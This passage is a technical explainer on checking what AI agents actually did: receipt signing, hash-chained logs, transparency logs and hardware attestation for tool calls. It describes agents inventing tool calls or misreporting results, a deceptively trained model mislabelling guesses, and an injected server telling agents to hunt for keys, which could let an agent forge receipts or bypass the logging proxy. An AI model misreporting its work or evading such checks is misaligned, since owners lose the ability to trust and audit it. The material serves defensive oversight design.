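| False "nothing found" | 91.3% | 35% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 55% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 48% |

NABAOS also raised fewer false alarms on the 600 correct answers (4% against 12%). It added less than 15 milliseconds per answer, while asking twice added three to five seconds.

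These rates are probably approximate. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types are equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of their rates, which is about 87%. With 200 cases per type, each rate should also be a multiple of half a percent, and none is. Basu may have averaged several runs. A larger uncertainty is that real errors may not look like the inserted ones. Basu acknowledges that a model can paraphrase a tool's reply in a subtly misleading way without contradicting any field of the receipt.

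NABAOS also assumes that the model cooperates. About 92% of answers from Claude models included the labels, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 85% for models with downloadable weights. The program treats an unlabelled answer as unsupported, which is safe but unhelpful. A model trained to deceive could label every guess as direct tool output. But it would still have trouble inventing calls or changing counts, because the program can check those against the receipts without the labels.

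When the agent delegates work to another company's agent, the runtime cannot write receipts for the remote agent's steps. NABAOS instead fetches every web page the remote agent cites, repeats any calculations, and looks for impossible dates or figures that other sources contradict. Fetching the pages caught 78.4% of invented web addresses, and these checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds. Some sites block the second request or change their pages in the meantime, which causes errors. Even if a page exists and supports the claim, the remote agent may not have read it.

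### Who can check a receipt

The authentication code in NABAOS is an HMAC, a hash that mixes in a secret key *k* with the message *m*:

*t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

To check *t*, the verifier computes it again from *k* and *m*, so anyone who can check a code can also make one. This is not a problem inside NABAOS, where the same runtime does both. But if the owner's firm gave *k* to an auditor, either of them could forge receipts, just as either end of a TLS connection can fabricate a transcript of it.

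A digital signature is made with a secret key and checked with a public key, so being able to check signatures doesn't let someone make them. *Message Authentication*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of computer defences, lists the advantage of signatures over shared keys as letting a third party verify who sent a message. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government standard, calls this property non-repudiation, because signers cannot easily deny their signatures later.

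The verifier must also get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a related gap in an early revision of the Acta draft, a proposed format for signed receipts. A forger could write any receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and a careless verifier would accept it. The draft now requires verifiers to take the key from a source they already trust, such as the issuer's authenticated website or their own settings.

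### Keeping the key away from the agent

NABAOS keeps the signing key from the model, but many agents can run commands on the computer where their runtime stores the key. An outsider might exploit this with instructions like those from Deadbugz, the server that told agents to search for login keys and cloud credentials. An agent that followed them could find the signing key too, then sign receipts for calls it never made.

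*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) presents a free software library that moves the key into a proxy running as a separate process. Before the proxy starts a tool server, it removes the key from the settings that the server would otherwise inherit. In 40 test calls, no key leaked this way. If the owner stores the key in a file instead, the proxy needs its own user account or container, because programs under the same account can usually read each other's files. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement in which another machine checks each call and keeps the log, and the agent's runtime holds neither keys nor rules.

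Even a well-protected proxy can record only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run shell commands might send the invoice with a mail program and leave no receipt, so the owner must block such routes. Epistemic Guard's proxy also handles only tool servers that run as local programs, so to use it with a remote server, the owner needs a local program that relays the messages.

### What Acta, CATP and Epistemic Guard sign

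Acta, CATP and Epistemic Guard all make signed receipts on the caller's side. Acta and CATP sign the decision to allow a call, while Epistemic Guard signs the call together with its result.

| | Acta | CATP | Epistemic Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contents | Tool name, decision, time and, optionally, a hash of the rules | Decision, time, and hashes of the rules and the requested action | Inputs, hash of the reply, whether the call ran and whether it succeeded |
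| Evidence that the tool replied | None | None | Yes |
| Weakness found in review or testing | Some verifiers could accept a forger's own key | The verifier accepted receipts that contradicted the log | The check on the agent's wording flagged many honest replies |

An Acta receipt records, for example, that a set of rules allowed an agent to call the email tool at 14:32. Farley warns that such a receipt proves only that the call was allowed, because the tool may have failed or never run. To record the result, software has to issue another receipt after the call. The draft reports no measurements, but outsiders have tested the format by building on it. Michael Msebenzi wrote an independent verifier from the previous revision and found that sections of that revision gave conflicting instructions about which bytes to sign, so two programs that followed different sections would have rejected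 each other's genuine receipts. Farley corrected this in August 2026.

Acta is an Internet-Draft, a working document that its author submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can write an Internet-Draft, and drafts have "no formal status" (IETF, *Internet-Drafts*). Acta is an individual draft, so it is one person's proposal and expires after six months unless its author renews it. Companies can still adopt a draft, and Microsoft's toolkit for governing agents bases the outer layer of its receipts on Acta. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a competing format in which the caller can add its own signature to the same record, and Epistemic Guard can translate its receipts into another draft format, AER-1. An owner therefore cannot assume that two products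 will read each other's receipts.

CATP (Zhou, 2026) works with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. It checks each action the agent requests against the owner's rules and saves the decision to disk before letting the agent proceed. If the owner has set rules and CATP cannot save the record, it blocks the action. In eight trials that used the real agent programs but had a script choose the actions instead of a model, the allowed actions ran and the forbidden ones had no effect.

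Zhou then used a valid key to sign receipts that contradicted the log, such as a receipt giving the opposite decision from the log entry it pointed to. The verifier accepted five such contradictions because it checked the signature and the log separately but did not compare every field that the receipt and the log entry shared. It handled eight of 13 test cases correctly at first, and all 13 after Zhou added the missing comparisons. Anyone who builds a receipt checker could make the same mistake, since each check passes when run alone.

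CATP can also lose information before it signs anything. It first converts each agent's request into a common format, and for Codex it joins the parts of a command with spaces. Two commands that print "a b" and "ab" can become the same line of text and so get the same hash. The receipt then matches both, and no later check can recover which one the agent requested. Zhou showed this with made-up inputs and did not demonstrate an attack. A missing detail can also weaken the rules. In another test with made-up inputs, a rule against writing to a folder called "secrets" stopped Claude Code but not Codex, whose file-edit requests have no separate field for the location.

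Epistemic Guard is a proxy that signs its receipt after the reply arrives. It distinguishes four outcomes: the tool completes the call, reports that it failed, rejects the request before running it, or crashes partway. The proxy logs a crash as a call that ran but did not succeed, so the agent cannot cite that call as proof of success. Maxwell caused each outcome ten times, and the proxy recorded all 40 correctly. It also rejected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

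Checking the agent's wording against the receipts was much less reliable. Epistemic Guard uses a small language model to find sentences in which the agent claims to have done something, then looks for a matching receipt. It judged 93.2% of 250 stored replies correctly. Maxwell also tested it on 60 new replies from agents using live tools. It caught 25 of the 26 replies that contained false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones, so its accuracy was 77%. A checker that never flagged anything would have scored 57%. The receipts helped, since Epistemic Guard's model scored 58% without them.

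Six of the 13 false alarms involved tools with unfamiliar names, and the other seven involved statements that the agent had tried something and failed. Maxwell accepts these errors because a false alarm leads to only one retry, while an undetected false claim can corrupt later work. That is reasonable for reading a file, but an agent told that its claim to have sent an invoice lacks support might send the invoice again.

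### Chaining receipts into a log

A signature protects one receipt but does not stop someone from deleting it. Most of these systems therefore link the receipts in a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the hash of entry *n* covers its contents, its number and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *contents*ₙ)

If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Removing entry 50 or inserting a false one breaks the same link. The owner can still delete stored messages to erase private data without losing the record of each decision, because aiAuthZ's chain covers hashes of the messages rather than the messages themselves.

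*Offline-Verifiable Decision Receipts*, a tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit, says that the verifier will find the exact position of any deletion. This is true in the middle of a chain but not at the end, because if someone deletes the last 50 entries, the rest still form a valid chain. Farley points out that the newest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

Zhou tested a partial remedy on a log of 600 entries. An auditor kept a checkpoint, in effect a hash of the first 400 entries. CATP's own check accepted the log after Zhou cut it to 550 entries, and again after a cut to 350. The auditor could detect the cut to 350, because the checkpoint cannot be reproduced without all 400 entries, but could not detect the cut to 550. With more frequent checkpoints, fewer entries can be deleted undetected, provided each checkpoint reaches someone who keeps it safe.

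Checkpoints also guard against a complete rewrite of the log. Whoever controls both the log and the signing key can invent a new history, recompute every hash and re-sign every entry, and the result will pass all the internal checks. Only comparison with a checkpoint outside that person's control will reveal the rewrite. Publishing checkpoints can be cheap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) puts the cost of recording them on a low-cost blockchain at $2.30 per 100,000 events, with one checkpoint for every 100 events.

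The chain itself adds little delay or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, or roughly half a megabyte for a run with 1,000 events. CATP adds about 85 milliseconds to each call, but that figure includes loading the rules, making the decision and waiting until the record is safely on disk. Checking one of its receipts later takes about 174 milliseconds. Both delays are short compared with the time a language model usually needs to choose its next action.

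### When Alice's invoice goes missing

Suppose the owner's firm uses a proxy like Epistemic Guard's and Alice reports that invoice 4021 never came. The firm's log has a receipt with the right address, an input hash that matches the invoice, and a reply of "sent". If the staff trust their own proxy, they know that the agent made the call with the right inputs and that something went wrong after that. Without the receipt, they would first have to rule out that the agent had made up the call.

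The receipt covers only what crossed the boundary between the firm and the tool server, so its output hash proves only which reply came back. If the server lost the message or copied it to a stranger, as postmark-mcp did, the receipt would look exactly like one for a call to an honest server. Maxwell concedes that if a server falsely reports success, the receipt will be validly signed but false.

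The company that runs the email tool has little reason to accept the receipt. The firm's software wrote it and the firm holds the key, so the firm could have signed the same record without making the call. Moving the key from the agent to a proxy protects the owner against the agent, but it doesn't protect outsiders against the firm. If another company runs the agent and the proxy for the owner, the owner has as little reason to accept the receipt as the email tool's operator does. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) raises this objection to NABAOS and other systems that sign on the agent's side, and proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead.

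## Receipts signed by the service and kept in public logs

If the company that runs the email tool signs the receipt, it can't easily change the record later or dismiss it as something its customer made up. The owner also gets a record that neither the agent nor the agent's operator could have forged. But the receipt is still the service's own statement about its work, and a tool server that wrongly replies "sent" can sign that false reply too.

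### How Sello works

In Sello, Figuera's protocol based on this idea, the service encrypts each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. The service then publishes it in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The owner can find the receipts there without help from the agent or its operator. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost tag's position in a form that only the tag's owner can read.

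The email tool has usually had no contact with the owner, so it doesn't know the owner's encryption key. It can't safely ask the agent, because a compromised agent could supply someone else's key. Sello puts the owner's public encryption key inside the authorisation token, the signed credential the agent presents to show it may use the service. Changing the key would invalidate the issuer's signature on the token. The scheme relies on the issuer to put in the right key. If the agent's operator also issues the tokens, it can insert its own key.

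For the invoice to Alice, the service's side works like this:

1. The agent sends its request together with the token.
2. The tool server checks the issuer's signature on the token and reads the owner's key from it.
3. The server sends the email or refuses to.
4. It writes a short record with hashes of the input and output, a status ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
5. It encrypts the record with the owner's key and signs the result with its own key.
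6. It submits the signed receipt to one of the logs listed in the token, and the log returns a proof that it has added the receipt.

A small header stays readable and contains the ID of the server's key, the log's address and a hash of the token. The owner has a copy of the token, so the owner's software can compute the same hash and request every log entry that contains it. For each entry, the software checks the log address and the log's proof. It then looks up the server's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the record. The owner can then compare the hashes with the caller's own log. If the agent reports a call that no receipt confirms, the agent may have invented the call or the service may have failed to issue a receipt.

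The header reveals to anyone how many receipts share a token hash and which services signed them. Each tool server that receives the token can also compute its hash and find out which other services the agent used with the same token. An owner could limit this by giving the agent a separate token for each service.

The receipt is 467 bytes however long the email is, because it contains hashes instead of the text. On an Apple M2 laptop, Figuera measured a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. At the rate measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a mock log inside the same program, so the times exclude the network delay of reaching a real log. A server can avoid that delay by replying to the agent first and submitting the receipt afterwards. But the agent then has no receipt when it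 decides on its next step, and at first it can't tell a slow server from one that will never submit the receipt.

### Signet and XAIP

With Signet, a free tool for signing MCP calls, the agent signs its request. The server checks that signature, carries out the request, and signs a hash of its response together with the agent's receipt. In *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent*, willamhou gives the example of an order that the agent priced at 100 and the server recorded at 10,000. Because both signatures cover the same inputs, an outsider can see which price the agent signed.

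willamhou writes that neither party can then deny the exchange, but this is true only if the server signs. The server receives the agent's signed request before it has to sign anything, so it can keep the request and return an unsigned reply. Signet's own description offers server signatures "when you control both sides". Signet can also run as a proxy in front of an unmodified server, but the proxy then adds the second signature locally, on the caller's side, so it isn't evidence from the service.

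The XAIP draft is most useful when the remote party is another agent. That agent signs a record of the tool call it made and sends it to the caller, which can sign it too. The tool server signs nothing, so this works with existing servers. The draft recommends that, before signing, the caller check that the record matches a task it delegated. But the caller usually can't check the result, so its signature confirms the request and is little evidence of the outcome. xkumakichi warns that the two parties can still agree to sign a record of a call that never took place.

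| | Sello | Signet | XAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The called service | The agent signs the request and the server signs the response | The agent that used the tool and, optionally, the party that delegated the task |
| Does the tool server have to take part? | Yes | Yes, if the second signature is to come from the service | No |
| Where the record goes | A public log | A local log | Left to each user |
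| Main gap | The service may issue no receipt | The server may withhold its signature | No evidence from the tool itself |

### How a log proves that it contains a receipt

An owner could download a whole log to check that it contains a certain receipt. A Merkle tree, the structure behind most transparency logs, makes it possible to check this with only a few hashes. Take a log with four receipts, *r*₁ to *r*₄. The log's software hashes each receipt, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

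*h*₁ = H(*r*₁), *h*₂ = H(*r*₂), *h*₃ = H(*r*₃), *h*₄ = H(*r*₄)

*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = H(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The log's operator signs and publishes the root. Suppose the invoice receipt is *r*₃. To prove that the log contains it, the operator sends the owner *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The owner hashes *r*₃ to get *h*₃, combines that with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, and combines *h*₃₄ with *h*₁₂. If the result equals the published root, the receipt is in the log. To fake this proof, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

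An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log with a million receipts, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The operator can also prove that it has only added to the log. If four more receipts arrive, the new root is

root₈ = H(root₄, *h*₅₆₇₈)

where root₄ is the old root and *h*₅₆₇₈ covers the four new receipts. The owner already has root₄, so the operator needs to send only *h*₅₆₇₈. If it had changed or deleted *r*₂ in the meantime, the old root would no longer fit into the new one.

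A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, showing the owner one that contains the receipt and an auditor one that doesn't. Each log would pass these tests on its own. Logs guard against this with witnesses, independent organisations that remember the last root they saw and countersign a new one only if it extends the old. An owner who insists on countersignatures from several witnesses can be fairly confident that everyone sees the same log, unless the witnesses are working with the operator. Witnesses check only hashes and don't read the receipts, so they can't tell whether an email was sent.

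### SCITT, the IETF's standard for such logs

The IETF has a working group on logs of this kind, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), which published its architecture as RFC 9943 in June 2026. The RFC is a Proposed Standard with IETF consensus, unlike individual drafts such as Acta and XAIP. SCITT's terms can be confusing because a "receipt" is the log's signed proof of inclusion, while a record like Sello's is a "signed statement".

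*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues), the text of that standard, requires a log to verify who signed each statement before adding it. The log must also record its rules for accepting statements, so an auditor can later check whether the operator followed them. A logged statement may still be false, because logging proves only that the signer made it.

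A companion specification for the logs' web interface was in the last stage before publication in early July 2026, according to the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The standard was written for software supply chains, and its extension to agents is at a much earlier stage. The list had 14 related drafts by individuals, at least eight of them about AI.

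Some of these drafts log caller-side records rather than receipts from the service. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), for example, the agent's operator signs the record. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) links an agent's receipts in a hash chain and registers them in a log so that nobody can cut off the end of the chain unnoticed. This closes a gap in the caller-side logs described earlier, but the called service has still not committed itself to anything.

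### Services that lie

If the email tool loses the invoice but signs a receipt with the status "success", the receipt passes every check in Sello. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from different services. An agent that buys a printer may call both a shop and a payment processor, so a genuine purchase should leave a receipt from each. If only the shop issued one, the agent's owner has reason to doubt that receipt. Figuera presents this as an extra defence, not a guarantee, because the two companies could collude or have the same owner. Comparing receipts also wouldn't reveal the lost invoice, because the agent called only the email tool.

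More precise wording could prevent some honest errors. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) distinguishes actions a system has "dispatched" from those it has "confirmed". A record may use "confirmed" only if it includes a hash of the response the system observed. An email tool that has only queued the message would have to write "dispatched", and the owner would know to ask Alice. A dishonest operator could still invent a response and hash it.

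A signed receipt is useful to the owner even if it is false. If Alice's mail provider shows that no message arrived, the owner can produce the email company's signature on the claim that it sent one. This gives a company with a reputation to lose a reason to be careful about what it signs, but it won't deter an anonymous operator who can start again under a new name.

### Calls that leave no receipt

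A service can also do the work without issuing a receipt, and an agent can use services that never issue any. In both cases, the log looks the same as if the agent had been idle. Figuera proposes that the token name a few services that must post a "heartbeat" receipt at a fixed interval, whether or not the agent calls them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that somebody is suppressing receipts. Figuera has not built this, and notes that the agent's operator might be able to block the heartbeats as well. The owner would also learn nothing from heartbeats about calls to services outside the scheme.

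*Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026) describes signed records that show when an exchange was not completed. The calling company signs its request, the other company signs a statement of what it did in response, and each acknowledges the other's statement. If the exchange breaks off, the caller records whether it could not confirm delivery, the other side ran out of time, or the other side refused to sign. The caller can register this incomplete record in a log, which shows when the complaint was registered. But because the caller wrote the complaint, an outsider can't be sure that the request ever arrived.

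A stricter approach is to treat a missing receipt as a failed call. Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting any signed statement without proof from a trusted log that the log contains it. A caller could likewise withhold payment, or delay its next step, until the receipt is in the log. This pressures the service to log its receipts, but it adds the log's delay to every call that matters. The caller also shouldn't repeat a call just because the receipt is missing, since Alice may already have the invoice.

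Even this rule can't reveal an action nobody asked for. The operator of a remote version of postmark-mcp would issue a correct receipt for the email to Alice and none for the copy to the stranger. The log would then contain one receipt for the one call, as the owner expects.

### Logs that withhold entries

An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the owner has received all the matching receipts. Figuera gives the example of a log that holds 20 receipts for a token and returns ten. Each of the ten has a valid signature and a valid proof, and nothing about them indicates that ten more exist.

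This can also happen by accident. The owner may search a different log from the one the service used, or the right log may contain the entry but have no index for finding it. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses as its reference, does not index the header field with the token hash, so an owner may need extra software to search it.

Figuera lists three remedies:

- The log's operator could sign a statement that its answer includes every matching entry up to a certain log size. If a withheld receipt turned up later, the owner could prove that the statement was false. Sello does not yet have a way to request such a statement.
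- The owner could download the log and search it without the operator's help. This defeats any withholding, but a log with a billion Sello receipts would take up 467 gigabytes before counting any proofs.
- Services could submit each receipt to several independent logs, and the owner could search all of them. Every log would then have to withhold the same receipt to hide it.

A hash chain through each service's receipts for a token, like the one in Toraman's records, would help too, because the log's operator could then hide only the latest receipts without being noticed. But even a full copy of the log contains only what services chose to submit, so it can't show that the receipts cover everything the agent or the service did.

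### Repeated receipts and stolen keys

A service that has sent one email can encrypt and sign the same record again, so that the log seems to show two. Sello therefore has the owner's software count receipts as one event if they have the same key, token, action and hashes and fall within the same second. But the service sets the time on each receipt, so it can get past this rule by dating the copy a minute later. The rule can also count two emails as one when both were actually sent within the same second, hiding a duplicate the owner would want to know about.

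Mih's scheme for two-sided records avoids both problems. Each signed request contains a nonce, and the service may sign only one statement of what it did for each request. A second statement about the same request breaks the rules, whatever its date. Two genuine requests have different nonces, so they can be told apart.

A thief who copies the service's signing key can issue receipts that pass every check. Sello's registry of service keys lists the date from which a stolen key is no longer valid, and the owner rejects any receipt added to the log on or after that date. The owner uses the log's date because a thief can write any date inside a receipt but can't backdate its entry in the log.

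If the key is stolen on 1 June and the company revokes it from 10 June, the owner will still accept forged receipts logged in those nine days. Revoking the key from 1 June would exclude them, but also all the genuine receipts from the same days. A dishonest company could claim an early theft to get rid of receipts it regrets.

XAIP verifiers use the keys that the signer lists at the time of the check, so a signer that replaces its key may make its genuine old receipts impossible to verify. Sello avoids this in routine key changes by keeping old keys in the registry. But if the owner loses the decryption key, all the owner's past receipts become permanently unreadable.

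### Why a service would issue receipts

Figuera put Sello's adoption in 2026 at zero. The extra computation is too small to explain this. A more likely reason is that a receipt gives customers evidence to use against the service and brings the service little in return. Sello's readable headers would also let competitors count a service's receipts and the different tokens they were issued for, which is a fair guide to how much business it does.

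Regulation could make services sign receipts. Figuera points to the EU AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems and requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs for six months. In August 2026, Gomes Marques's *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* proposed a way to match the fields of agent receipts to these and other rules. But that draft has no legal force, and a duty to keep logs does not by itself require signatures from outside companies. A firm could probably meet that duty with caller-side records, so the email tool's operator would have no new reason to sign.

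Payment seems a more promising way to get services to issue receipts, because a caller has the most influence over a service before paying it. Figuera suggests that payment systems for agents release money only to services that issue a receipt. The XAIP draft suggests that they require both signatures for payments above a certain amount. These rules would reduce the number of missing receipts, but a service could collect its money just as easily with a false one. Figuera also suggests that services with receipts could charge more, which depends on customers caring enough about receipts to pay the higher price.

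Mih's two-sided exchange also benefits the service. If the firm's agent supplied the wrong address for Alice, the email company could produce the firm's signed request to show that the mistake was the firm's. It could also prove that it had refused a request and that the firm knew this. Business messaging standards such as AS2 already provide signed delivery receipts, which show that a message arrived but not what the recipient did with it.

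Services could install signing software today. willamhou offers Signet's server package as a free download and says that adding a signature to each response takes three lines of code, but names no outside company that uses it to sign. XAIP and Mih's proposals are individual drafts that nobody has to follow. For now, an owner who wants signed receipts will probably have to negotiate them with each service.

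### Receipts that outlast their algorithms

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer standards that the US agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers are not affected. Neither company named the affected algorithms, and CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* also describes them as undisclosed, so there is no public evidence that the findings affect any receipt format.

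Receipts may have to serve as evidence for years, and their algorithms may not stay secure that long. Sello, Signet and XAIP all sign with Ed25519, which is not one of the quantum-resistant standards. The NSA wants operators of sensitive government systems to be able to replace one algorithm with another, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Formats differ in how easy this is. SCITT and Sello use a message format with a field that names the signature algorithm. Version 1 of XAIP allows only Ed25519 signatures and SHA-256 hashes, so changing either would require a new version.

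New receipts can use a new algorithm, but old ones need further protection. Mih's capsule draft describes a method called re-anchoring. Suppose the firm has a receipt from 2026, signed with Ed25519, and the log's proof for it. In 2028, someone hashes both and registers that hash in a log that uses a newer algorithm. If Ed25519 fails in 2035, anyone could forge a receipt dated 2026, but the forgery would have no matching entry from 2028. A checker verifies the newer log's proof, confirms that the hash matches the old receipt, and then checks the old receipt as usual. This can be repeated each time an algorithm ages, but each new entry must be made before the old algorithm fails.

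Re-anchoring can't protect the secrecy of a receipt. In Sello, anyone can copy the encrypted receipts from the public log and keep them until somebody breaks the encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A decrypted Sello receipt would show the time and status of each call and the hashes of its input and output, which a reader could use to guess an input or output that is short or predictable. SCITT also lets a signer register only a hash of a record and keep the record itself elsewhere. That leaves much less in public to decrypt, but the owner then depends on the service, or on another private store, to supply the record.

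## Checking which code ran with hardware attestation

A receipt signed by the email company identifies the company but not the program that handled the invoice. The company could publish the code for a harmless email tool and run a different tool on its own machines. Hardware attestation can expose the substitution. The processor in the company's machine signs a report of which software it loaded, using a key that the company can't normally reach, and the caller checks the report before sending any data.

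### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the machine can read and change every program on it. On a rented cloud machine, that includes the cloud company, whose hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) can read each customer's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. The memory inside a TEE is encrypted, so neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read it (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

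Some TEEs protect only a small piece of a program, called an enclave. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so an operator can usually move a tool server into one of these confidential virtual machines without rewriting it. The protection doesn't cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models, but some Nvidia GPUs have their own protected mode.

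Isolation alone does little for the caller, because the tool server's operator decides what to put inside. The caller also needs a measurement, which is a hash that depends on all the software the machine loaded. The machine hashes each component before starting it and combines the result with the hashes so far:

*m*ₙ = H(*m*ₙ₋₁, H(*component*ₙ))

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how attestation works in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the application. A modified layer can't hide the change because the previous layer has already recorded its hash.

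### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the email tool's operator runs its server in a confidential virtual machine. Before sending the invoice, the caller's software asks for an attestation:

1. The caller's software sends the server a nonce.
2. The server's program creates a new key pair inside the TEE and keeps the secret key there.
3. The program gives the processor a hash of the nonce and the new public key.
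4. The processor puts this hash and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key held in the chip.
5. The server sends back the report, the public key and the certificates for the chip's key.
6. The caller's software checks all of these.
7. If they pass, it uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the invoice.

With *pk* for the new public key, the signed report is

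*report* = Sign(*m*, H(*nonce*, *pk*))

The caller's software first checks that a genuine chip signed the report. It uses the chip maker's public key, which it already holds, to verify a certificate for the individual chip. This check is reliable only if the chip keeps its own key secret. Next, the software compares the measurement in the report with the reference value for the approved version of the email tool. Finally, it recomputes the hash from its own nonce and the public key it received, and checks that the result matches the hash in the report. An old report, perhaps from before a malicious update, would fail this check because its hash would come from a different nonce.

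The public key ties the report to the connection. Without it, an operator could run the expected code on one machine to produce reports and send the invoice to another. The encrypted connection must also end inside the TEE, because a gateway that decrypts the traffic on the way can read and change the invoice. An IETF draft, *draft-mihalcea-seat-use-cases*, argues for building attestation into the set-up of secure connections, so that the caller would learn both who runs the server and which software it runs at that point. MCP has no place for an attestation report, so for now each caller and operator would have to arrange this exchange themselves.

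### Who does the checking

RATS, the IETF's general description of remote attestation, divides the process into roles. The IETF published it in 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard.

| RATS role | In the email example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine running the email tool | The signed report |
| Endorser | The chip maker | A certificate for the chip's key |
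| Reference value provider | Whoever publishes the expected measurement | The reference value |
| Verifier | The software or service that checks the report | A verdict |
| Relying party | The caller | The decision to send the invoice or not |

One party can hold several roles, so the caller's software can act as its own verifier. But reports differ between chip makers and can be complicated, so callers often leave the checking to a specialised service. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the caller forwards the report to a verifier and waits for the verdict. In the passport model, the server gets a signed verdict in advance and shows it to every caller. This saves a busy server time, but the verdict may be out of date, and the caller has to accept a verifier that the operator chose.

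The choice of verifier matters because a verifier could approve a machine that should have failed. Google Cloud offers a service that checks reports from its own confidential machines and issues signed verdicts. An owner who relies on it trusts Google both to host the email tool and to check the machine it runs on. Google's Confidential Space can use a verifier run by Intel instead, according to NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*. If the machine has an Intel processor, the owner already has to trust Intel, so this adds no new company to trust.

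A verifier can also accept only particular machines instead of every genuine chip from a manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues recommend considering this because someone who physically holds a device can attack it in more ways. An attacker might buy a genuine chip, tamper with it at home and use it to answer calls meant for the email company.

### Tying the measurement to code that somebody has read

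A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded the software from which the reference value was computed. If the operator publishes the reference value but keeps the software private, the caller learns only that the machine loaded the software the operator chose. For example, the operator of a remote postmark-mcp server could publish the measurement of the version that secretly blind-copies emails, and every check would pass.

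The owner therefore needs someone to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program. Confirming this is hard because compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files. The compiler may include the date, for example, and a single different byte changes the whole measurement. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets identical files. A reviewer can then compute the measurement independently and compare it with the one in the attestation report.

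If a build isn't reproducible, a trusted build service can compile the source and sign a statement linking it to the result. In *Transparency has value*, deeglaze suggests publishing the source with a container holding the compiler and other build tools. Owners have to trust the build service, whereas they could check a reproducible build themselves.

Each time an operator updates its server, the measurement changes. A transparency log of releases lets callers accept updates without approving each version by hand. The operator logs the measurement of every release, and the caller's software refuses any server whose measurement isn't in the log. An operator that wants to run a malicious version must then publish that version's measurement where everyone can see it, and can't secretly give one customer a special version.

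Logging a release still doesn't protect anyone until someone examines it. If callers accept new entries immediately, a malicious version can steal emails in the hours before a reviewer reads it. An owner can wait until an independent reviewer has signed the release, but this also delays security fixes. Reviewers can do little with hashes alone, so the operator also has to publish the source code, or at least the compiled program.

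*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) combines open source, reproducible builds, signed endorsements and logs into one scheme. It points out that this costs companies money without an immediate, clear benefit, which may discourage smaller ones. There is also no finished standard yet for publishing reference values. The IETF's proposed format, CoRIM, was still a draft in March 2026 (IETF, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*).

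If an operator does all of this, attestation can support the claim that the server did nothing else, which receipts can't. A reviewer who finds no blind copy in the code knows that the measured program doesn't contain one. Reading the code would also have exposed Deadbugz, whose public source contained the switch to malicious descriptions after three calls.

### Omega: one report for the input, policy, model and result

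Attesting a remote agent is harder than attesting an email tool. The agent's behaviour depends on a language model, instructions and often small add-on files that adjust the model, and these may come from different companies. A confidential virtual machine's ordinary measurement covers the software it started with, but not a model it loads later or the request it is working on.

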